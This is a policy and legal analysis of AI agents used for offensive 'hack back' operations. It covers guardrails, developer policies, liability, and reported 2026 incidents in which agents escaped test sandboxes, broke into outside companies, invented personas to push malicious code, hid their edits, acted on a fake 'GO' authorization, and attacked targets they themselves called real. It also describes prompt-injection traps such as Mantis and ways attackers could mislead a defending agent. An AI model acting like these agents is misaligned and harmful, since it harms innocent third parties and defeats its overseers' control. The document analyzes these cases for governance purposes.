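| Stricter reporting, including to Congress | Officials or companies hiding mistakes | Depends on somebody noticing the mistake |

These guardrails work fairly well against an agent that breaks its limits. Testing may reveal beforehand that the agent tends to do so, monitoring and a shutdown switch may interrupt it, and logs and reports help officials correct the next one. Penalties give the company a reason to pay for these measures. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that agents are more likely to exceed what the directors approved and could cost a company its bond "at machine speed".

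They work much less well for the 15 innocent servers, because in those cases the agent stays within its mandate, so the monitor flags nothing and the log records a successful operation. Testing could at least measure the agent's error rate, so the directors would know how many mistakes to expect. Narrowing the targets might help if officials excluded gangs that work mainly through hijacked machines. But the list also needs an independent check of who owns each machine and a limit on how many machines an agent may enter before a person looks at the results. With a limit of 20, the directors might discover the first mistake before the agent had made the other 14.

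Bearman says officials could adjust the guardrails as methods of controlling agents improve. The ownership check would still be worth keeping, because an agent that follows instructions perfectly can still act on an inaccurate list.

### Legal authority that software can read

Blycha and colleagues propose writing the legal permission in a form that software can apply. A public registry would list each agent with the person or company responsible for it. The agent's authority would come from a document that combines ordinary legal text with clauses that software can check. Before each act, a program outside the agent would allow the act, deny it, forward the question to a central system with more information, or escalate it to a human.

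Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance". They compare it to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, where the person who sets them is fairly held responsible for the resulting trades. On this view, the directors exercise their judgement when they approve the clauses, and the software applies it thousands of times.

Several parts of the design would suit an offensive mandate. An agent could pass on only some of its authority to a helper agent, so it could not get around its limits by creating a less restricted copy. If the government withdrew the main agent's permission, its helpers would lose theirs too. A military system that lost contact with its commanders would keep its authority only within a set area, period and class of target. Because reviewers tire, too many requests for human approval would trigger narrower limits or a second approver. A named person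 would sign each approval, though Blycha and colleagues concede that the system cannot ensure that the person thinks carefully before signing.

One of the architecture's main protections would be missing in a hack back. When two companies' agents deal with each other, each side checks the other's authority and can refuse. An agent that hacks back enters the gang's server, or the hospital's, without asking, as an intruder does, so neither server would check its authority. The directors would have to rely entirely on their own company's side of the system. There is also no real-world evidence yet that the architecture works. Blycha and colleagues list testing among the open questions and invite governments to discuss building it.

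Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, offer a simpler test adapted from the rules for self-driving cars. Regulators approve these cars for stated conditions, such as certain roads in good weather. Kang and colleagues would similarly allow automatic cyber defence only where the actions have clear limits, a person can interrupt them, the defender can recover from them, and investigators can reconstruct them from the evidence. They wrote the test for a company protecting its own network, but it would also work for offensive countermeasures. Disabling a server for 48 hours could pass, but most deletions would fail the recovery condition.

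### Permission from the model's developer

A company also needs an AI model whose developer allows this use. The directors' approval does not replace the developer's permission, and the developer can refuse or cut off access for its own reasons.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks, effective 15 September 2025. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic forbids users from bypassing security controls without authorization, creating malware or conducting denial-of-service attacks, among other things. It exempts lawful security work on systems the user owns, work "with the authorization of the system owner", and work within official schemes for reporting flaws. Users whose work triggers its real-time cyber safeguards can apply to a Cyber Verification Program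 for adjusted access.

That wording is a problem for a participating company, because the August programme exists to enter systems without the owner's authorization. The company could argue that the directors' approval is sufficient authorization to bypass security controls. That argument would be harder to make for malware and denial-of-service attacks, because those bans don't mention authorization. Verification would not obviously solve this, because relaxing the safeguards is different from replacing the owner's consent.

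OpenAI's vetting scheme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, lets approved users do more security work with GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, and may require further approval for a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The access is for internal use only, and users may not extend it to customers. A contractor that strikes back on behalf of hacked clients would therefore need to be careful about who used the model and for whom. A summary by the consultancy Gend, also titled *Trusted Access for Cyber*, says the scheme still aims to prevent data theft, malware and destructive or unauthorized testing.

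OpenAI also has a government tier, but limits it to "lawful, authorized defensive cybersecurity work" that supports an approved government mission or protects certain systems. Watching a gang's server to warn its next victims might qualify, but wiping the server would be hard to describe as defensive. A private customer that breaks the terms must also cover third parties' claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on the customer's liability.

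Published policies are an incomplete guide to what developers will permit, because governments can negotiate separate arrangements. Just Security notes that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, agreed in May 2026 to make models available on the Pentagon's classified systems. It also cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive operations. But the August programme belongs to the Justice Department and Homeland Security, so a participating company could not assume that a Pentagon deal covered it.

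### What downloadable models change

A company can avoid the developer's supervision by downloading a model and running it on its own machines. It may still have to accept a licence, but the developer cannot watch what the model does or switch it off. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that until recently, automated hacking required the most advanced models, which users could reach only through the developer. Recent research suggests that smaller, locally run models can now compete.

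This removes an outside check, so the monitor, the log and the shutdown switch become the company's responsibility. But a downloaded model stays the same until the company replaces it, which helps officials because the agent uses the model they tested. If the model runs on the developer's servers instead, the developer can update it, and the directors might not know that their test results no longer apply.

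Downloadable models aren't necessarily worse at keeping to limits. In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues, the downloadable GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were equally good at hacking when they had no limits. With limits, GLM-5.2 kept to them in 65 percent of runs and Haiku in 55 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. Trinity, which kept to the limits most often of the eight models, was also downloadable. But it solved only 12 percent of the tasks even without limits, so in some runs it probably kept to them only because it didn't get far enough to break them.

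Requiring human approval does not stop criminals, who can download the same models. Happe and colleagues describe keeping a person in the loop as a *safety* measure, which helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents, and not a *security* measure, because an attacker can approve the attack. A written-approval rule therefore slows only the companies that obey it. This puts them at a disadvantage, but a company that skips the review to keep pace with a gang still has no better way of knowing which servers are the gang's.

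## How well AI agents have kept within their limits

The ScopeBench results came from simulated assignments, but since July 2026 there has also been evidence from real systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have each disclosed cases in which agents acted against people and companies outside their task. Most of these agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Nobody had authorized any of them to strike back at an attacker, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how an agent with a lawful mandate would behave.

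### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with agents on other tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in this isolation, got online and left one another messages on a shared internal system. An unreleased research model did most of this.

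The agents were trying to cheat. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, first taking over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face, they ran commands on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Many agents already had the right flag but wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

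Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know whose model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system did not cover these tests.

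So for several days Hugging Face could not identify the source of the attack on it. If it had used an agent with standing permission to strike back, that agent could have traced the attack to the Modal customer's application, which the attacking agents had kept as a base. The customer, like the hospital in the four-server example, was innocent.

An agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission ("GO authorization arrived!") and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part. A few took destructive action to stop the others from moving private data, which was well meant but also unauthorized.

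OpenAI has since quarantined the research model and isolated such tests more strictly. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Hugging Face intrusion involved 17,000 events over a weekend. At that average pace, agents would generate about 180 more events in 30 minutes.

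### The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the Institute gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

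In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people, or their AI coding assistants, to run its programs. The maintainer refused the code. The Institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

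The actions began on 25 July. Staff learned of them on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. Nothing had been monitoring the agents as they worked. The Institute is now introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it no longer gives agents internet access by default. It also checks that each task has a permitted solution, because in some runs setup errors had led the agent to conclude that there was none. Those errors explain only part of the behaviour, since the agent also targeted outsiders in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

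The Institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought it needed to. A careful operations package under the August 2026 programme would include that instruction explicitly, and a follow-up experiment tested how much difference that kind of information makes.

### Telling the model that its target was real

On a long task, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 passages that suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nobody could be harmed. Separately,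 they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person.

With about four passages added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 passages added. After the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent. An operator would normally put such an order in the agent's main instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

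Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. An official who vets an agent by asking about its mandate could therefore get all the right answers and still learn little about what the agent will do.

The bad arguments in the models' answers all favored the conclusion that the target was fake. A common one in Mythos 5's answers was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. Another was the circular argument that a legitimate exercise would never authorize an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. A contractor's agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that the directors would never approve an attack on a hospital, so the target server can't belong to one.

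Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, each naming the target that was in scope. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
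| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. They also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs, so part of the improvement may be caution under observation. OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. However, Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its score may not predict how it would act on the real internet. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, since it held back mostly because it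 expected the attack to fail.

### A real company with the fictional target's name

The email company's agent might hit the wrong server. That happened in one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. All four took place in exercises from the same outside supplier. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Their instructions also did not list the systems in scope.

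Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the name of the exercise's fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because the names matched and the company's systems were reachable. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model attacked the same company in four separate runs, so having several agents check one another's choice of target might not have helped. However, when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This is the best evidence in these cases that a precise mandate would prevent some mistakes.

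Mythos 5 responded less well in another of the incidents. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed the package. The agent then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In Anthropic's replays, it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which was discovered only in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Such incidents therefore look very rare, although most of those transcripts presumably came from agents that could not reach an outsider.

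Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught them. The monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. If a participating company sends the government its agent's explanations, these could mislead reviewers in the same way, so reviewers need the agent's commands and independent facts about each target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the changes made in August, a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

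### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and notified each agency.

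Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The disclosures led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

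Small oversteps like these are easy to miss in an offensive operation. For example, an agent with permission to copy one folder from a gang's server might find that the useful files are in a locked folder next to it. Opening the locked folder would exceed that permission.

### How close the tests come to an approved operation

Ordinary customers do not get Mythos 5 with its filters off and an open internet connection. The filters and surrounding software make a large difference. OpenAI tested how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and harness from the public version of ChatGPT. The July incidents are therefore a poor guide to how an office assistant will behave.

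They are a better guide to how a participating company's agent would behave. A filter that blocks break-ins would also block the approved operation, so the company would need a model without some of the usual safeguards. Its agent would also have internet access and a target it might not be able to break into, and OpenAI identified impossible tasks as one of the main causes of the Hugging Face incident.

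The company could, however, take precautions that were missing in these incidents. It could list the permitted targets, have someone watch the operation live, and tell the agent to report failure if it can't get in. Some of this should help, judging by Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorization. But Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most of the 100 scenarios despite having a named target, so a list without live monitoring would be a weak safeguard for a model like that.

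Officials also can't assume that a more capable model will behave better or worse. In a separate analysis of its hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability, and suggested that a lot depends on how the developer trains the model. To be safe, officials need to test each version separately, in ways that the model doesn't recognize as a test of its conduct.

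### Three ways to lose control of an agent

In May 2026, two months before most of these incidents, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which are AI systems that could run long hacking operations largely by themselves. The study describes three ways an operator might lose control of such an agent, and the incidents that followed illustrate two of them. The eight guardrails for the August programme draw on this part of the study.

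Mythos 5 clearly pursued its goal in unwanted ways, since it never stopped trying to solve the exercise. The OpenAI agents misbehaved together. They divided up the work, shared what they found, and in some cases stopped working on their own tasks to gather access for the group. Agents can also build on each other's work without being in contact. In a separate run, another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In UK AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had created.

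The programs and accounts an agent leaves behind would be more dangerous in an offensive operation, because some of them would be on other people's machines. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but this does not remove what the agent has left on the attackers' servers. Whether anyone should be allowed to delete a runaway agent from strangers' computers is a separate question.

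The study's remaining danger, that an adversary takes over an agent, did not occur in any of these incidents. Researchers have taken over agents in experiments, and some of them propose doing so as a defence.

### Turning an attacker's agent against its owner

The best known design is Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). It relies on prompt injection, planting text that an AI model will treat as instructions. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an attacking agent connects to one, the reply includes instructions that the model reads but a person would probably not notice.

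The defender can set Mantis to a passive or an active mode. In the passive mode, the instructions keep the attacker's agent busy, for example by sending it through an endless set of fake folders, which wastes the attacker's time and money. In the active mode, they lead the agent to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded against more than 95 percent of automated attacks in the experiments.

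The passive mode works within the defender's own network and needs nobody else's permission. The active mode is counter-intrusion, even though the attacker's agent types the decisive command. It also endangers bystanders, because an attacker may run the agent on a hijacked server. If the gang were attacking from the hospital's computer, Mantis would break into that computer. Attacking agents can find such a base without being told to, as the agents inside the Modal customer's application did in July 2026.

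A later paper, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), widens the range of traps with ways to hide real assets from attacking agents, detect the agents with bait and stall them. A defender can do all this without touching another party's machine, so these methods avoid most of the legal risk of Mantis's active mode.

The 95 percent figure comes from models that are two years old, and newer models had mixed results in the incidents of 2026. The OpenAI agents readily followed messages from strangers. Mythos 5 was alert to traps, and in the replays it described the maintainer's project as "textbook prompt-injection bait". But the project was genuine, and the model used its suspicion as a reason to consider the maintainer a fair target. If decoys become common, agents may more often mistake an odd-looking real system for a fake that they can safely attack.

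### Leading a defender's agent to an innocent party

A defending agent reads text that its enemies have written, so attackers can use prompt injection against it too. In *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed that a hostile web server could take over an AI security tool examining it and potentially gain access to the tester's machine. They built several layers of protection into the tool but consider the weakness a recurring problem in systems based on language models. An agent that enters a gang's servers will spend most of its time reading files that the gang controls.

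If the gang in the four-server example expects the email company's agent and wants it to damage a clinic, the gang could try at least three methods, which require different defences.

The gang could leave false instructions on a rented server for the agent to connect to the clinic's address and erase what it finds there. The monitor that David and colleagues designed would block the connection if the clinic was not on the list of targets.

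**False evidence.** The gang could instead hijack the clinic's computer and use it to send commands to infected machines. If the mandate covers any computer that controls the gang's malware, it would then cover the clinic's. The monitor would allow the agent to attack it, without anyone having given the agent a false instruction. Only a fixed list of targets, or a separate check of who owns each machine, would protect the clinic.

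**False authorization.** The gang could plant a message that appears to come from the two executive directors and approves a fifth server as a target. The OpenAI agent accepted a stranger's "GO", which suggests that some models would act on such a message, especially if it set a short deadline. The decision to add a target should rest with software that the agent can't alter, rather than with the model. That software should accept new targets only through a channel that the gang's files can't reach, and only after verifying the directors' digital signatures.

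The gang might also choose its victim to cause a diplomatic dispute, for instance by routing its attack through a ministry in country B. The agent would then disable a government computer based on evidence the gang had planted on it. A human reviewer could also be fooled, but would at least have time to call the ministry.

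## Who is liable when an agent damages the wrong system

Suppose the gang's false evidence leads the email company's agent to erase the hospital's server in country C. The hospital spends $2 million rebuilding its systems, loses $5 million in income while it turns patients away, and pays $1 million to have some of them treated elsewhere. No patient is seriously hurt, but the hospital wants to recover the $8 million.

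The owner of the damaged system could sue the original attackers if anyone knew who they were. In practice, it will seek compensation from the company that used the agent, the company's staff, the developer of the AI model and, if Washington approved the operation, the US government. This section first considers operations that had no official approval.

### Whose intention counts in a criminal case

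The CFAA's damage offences depend on what a person knew or intended. When a person sets the goal and software chooses the act, a lot probably depends on the instruction. The company's security manager might have given the agent any of these three:

**"Erase these four servers."** A person acts knowingly if she is practically certain of what will happen, and intentionally if she wants it to happen. The manager who gave this order never saw the agent's commands, but she knew it would send some and wanted them to do damage. Mistaking the hospital's server for the gang's does not excuse her, because wiping the gang's servers would also have been a crime.

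Suppose the manager tells the agent, "Get our messages back," and it copies the messages, then wipes the server to hide its tracks. She didn't want the server wiped, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intentional damage. But she did intend the break-in. If she also knew there was a serious risk of damage and ignored it without good reason, she was reckless, and a loss as large as the hospital's could mean up to five years in prison. If the risk never occurred to her, the maximum is one year for a first offence.

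A manager tells an agent to defend the company's network and never leave it, but the agent follows an intruder out and wipes a server. Each of the damage offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires somebody to intend the damage or the break-in. The manager intended neither, and the agent isn't a legal person, so its plans can't count as that intent. She may therefore not have committed an offence under the Act, even if she knew the agent sometimes strayed. The company would probably not be criminally liable either, since a corporation normally commits a federal crime only through a person who works for it.

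Blycha and colleagues argue that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a company "knows or ought to know" that this kind of harm can happen. "Ought to know" is enough for negligence in a civil case, but recklessness requires proof that the manager actually knew. An email from her engineers about the Mythos 5 incidents would be strong evidence that she did.

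In the first case, if the directors of the government's August 2026 programme had approved wiping the server at that address, the manager could say she believed she had authorization. A prosecutor would then find it hard to prove criminal intent, even if the directors had listed the wrong address.

### What the company would owe

The hospital can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. Raghavan and colleagues note that innocent parties hit by mistake can use the CFAA's civil remedy, which has a two-year time limit. All $8 million probably counts as loss, because the law's definition covers repairs, lost revenue and other costs of an interruption in service. The hospital must still show that somebody violated the CFAA with the required intent, though the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. Under the third instruction, its CFAA claim would probably fail.

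The owner of the damaged system could then claim **negligence**, which requires only that the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula that courts and law schools still use. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

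Suppose 2 percent of the servers an agent lists as targets belong to bystanders, and one bystander in a hundred would lose $8 million. The expected harm is at least 0.02 × 0.01 × $8 million, or $1,600 per target. A half-hour check of who owns the server might cost $100. On these invented figures, skipping the check is clearly negligent. However, if the gang's false evidence would have fooled a careful reviewer too, the check would not have saved the hospital, and the company might owe nothing.

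Negligence law also often prevents people from recovering purely financial losses. The hospital would argue that the agent damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. An American court might also apply country C's law, because the harm happened there.

**Strict liability** would make the company pay for the damage even if it had been careful. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care. Sending an agent into strangers' computers arguably fits that description, but Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for companies that deploy agents "a live legal question".

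The manager is personally liable for her own negligence, though the hospital will mostly pursue the company because it has more money. California requires employers to cover employees' losses from obeying instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed they were unlawful. An engineer who warned that the operation was illegal and then carried it out could therefore end up worse off than a colleague who never considered whether it was legal.

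### California's ban on blaming the AI

Arguing that the agent acted alone may not protect the company from liability. After its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a bill on the subject, cited that case and found no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence.

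California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Business groups worried that the bill would also bar evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The email company could still argue that the gang's deception caused the loss, or that the hospital had ignored warnings about its hijacked server.

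Suppose a jury blames the hospital for 10 percent of its loss, the AI developer for 20 percent and the company for 70 percent. The hospital's award falls to $7.2 million. In a negligence case, California normally lets an injured party collect all of its financial loss from any one defendant, so the company might have to pay the full $7.2 million and then pursue the developer for its share.

AB 316 doesn't apply to criminal cases, and it won't help the hospital if a court applies country C's law. The hospital must still prove every part of its claim, including negligence if that is what it alleges.

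### How scholars would treat an agent's mistake

Employers are generally liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a company's analyst negligently wiped a hospital's server, the hospital would not need to prove that her managers were negligent too. But an AI agent isn't an employee, so if an agent wiped the server, the hospital would have to prove that a person chose, instructed or supervised it badly. A company could therefore become harder to sue by replacing its analyst with software.

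Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue against that result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They think current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, and that the law should judge what these systems do by objective standards. A company shouldn't get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. In the hospital's case, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful human operator would have wiped the server on the same evidence, and the company would pay if the answer was no.

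Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He favours strict liability for the harms that advanced AI systems cause, and punitive damages when an incident shows that something much worse could have happened. A jury could then make the company pay damages for the risk to patients even though nobody died.

Ryan Abbott takes nearly the opposite view in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He worries that strict liability discourages companies from using machines that are safer than people. He would apply the ordinary negligence test to a machine's actions once its maker shows that it is safer than a reasonable person. Under that test, the hospital would bear the loss if the gang's trick would have fooled a reasonable analyst.

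In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as having legal duties, and that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws. That would help if the company had no permission. But in an approved operation, the agent would have to decide whether the approval was genuine and whether country C's hacking law was one it had to obey.

Strict liability seems the best of these approaches for offensive countermeasures. The hospital gained nothing from the operation and had no chance to refuse it, yet Ayres and Balkin's test would leave it with an $8 million loss if the mistake was reasonable. Abbott's concern is weaker here because there is not yet good evidence that agents choose targets more safely than people do.

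### The agent's developer

Raghavan and colleagues think the network operator, the software developer and the company that deployed the agent could be liable for the agent's unauthorized acts. The hospital would have trouble suing the developer under the CFAA, though, because the statute excludes civil suits over negligent software design.

The hospital could also sue the developer under product liability law, which can make the maker of a defective product owe damages even to a bystander. But American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over the design of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The hospital's case against the developer would be harder to win if the company had removed the model's safeguards or broken the developer's terms. It would be easier if the developer had supplied an unfiltered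 version for offensive work, knowing that it tended to attack outsiders.

If country C belongs to the European Union, its law will soon settle part of the liability question. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only people and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so an injured patient could claim under it but the hospital could not.

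The closest American test of this liability question is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance law, so its case doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

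In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the return of money to those who lost it, changes to the company's practices, and any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A ruling against OpenAI would not automatically make a developer liable for a customer's operation, because OpenAI was running these agents itself.

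Florida has sued OpenAI for negligence and strict liability, among other things, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but it could clarify when strict liability applies to an AI developer.

### When the company works for the government

If the company belongs to the August 2026 programme and the directors approved its operation, the company would try to rely on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a contractor to build dikes on the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable if the government validly authorized the work and the contractor stayed within that authority.

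The Court clarified this rule in *GEO Group v. Menocal* on 25 February 2026. GEO ran an immigration detention centre where detainees had to clean common areas without pay and could do other work for $1 a day. When detainees sued, GEO said it shared the government's immunity. The Court rejected this in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence that it acted lawfully, but does not protect it from being put on trial. If a judge rejects the defence early in the case, the contractor must normally wait until the case ends to appeal.

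Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative working for one of Fluor's subcontractors had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, and a soldier injured by the bomb sued Fluor for poor supervision. Lower courts had dismissed the case because it arose from combat. The justices voted six to three to let it continue because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor allegedly did wrong. Justice Samuel Alito objected that state courts would now examine military decisions in a war zone.

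Fluor had relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, but the government's contract required that design. *Boyle* protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. It doesn't protect a supplier if the government specifies only a result. In the Court's example, a contract for air conditioners sets only the cooling capacity, so state law can still require the maker to add a safety feature.

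For an offensive operation, the result would depend on what the directors wrote:

- If they told the company to run a particular command at the hospital's address, having listed it by mistake, *Yearsley* would probably protect the company.
- If they told it to "disable the gang's servers" and the agent chose the hospital's, the company looks more like the maker of the air conditioner and could be liable.
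- If they listed two servers in country B and the agent strayed into C, the company exceeded its authority and has no *Yearsley* defence.

Even in the first case, the directors' authority must be valid. *Hencely* cites the case of a naval captain named Little, who seized a Danish ship in the 1790s on the orders of the Secretary of the Navy. The orders went beyond what Congress had allowed, so the Supreme Court held Little personally liable despite his "pure intention". If a court found that the CFAA's exception for law enforcement doesn't cover contractors, a participating company could also be held liable.

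The government might also stop the case by claiming that a trial would reveal state secrets. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed on that ground a lawsuit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret prisoner transfers. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) advises companies to ask beforehand whether the government would make this claim for them.

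### Why the hospital probably can't sue Washington

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence by its employees. It generally doesn't cover contractors unless the government controls the details of their work and supervises it day to day. The programme's close oversight might let the hospital argue that this exception applies. The hospital could also sue the government over the directors' own negligence, since the act covers them, though it shields them from being sued personally.

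However, the act also excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this covers every injury suffered abroad, even if the negligent decision was made in the United States. A hospital in Ohio could avoid that exclusion but would face another, which covers decisions that involve policy judgement.

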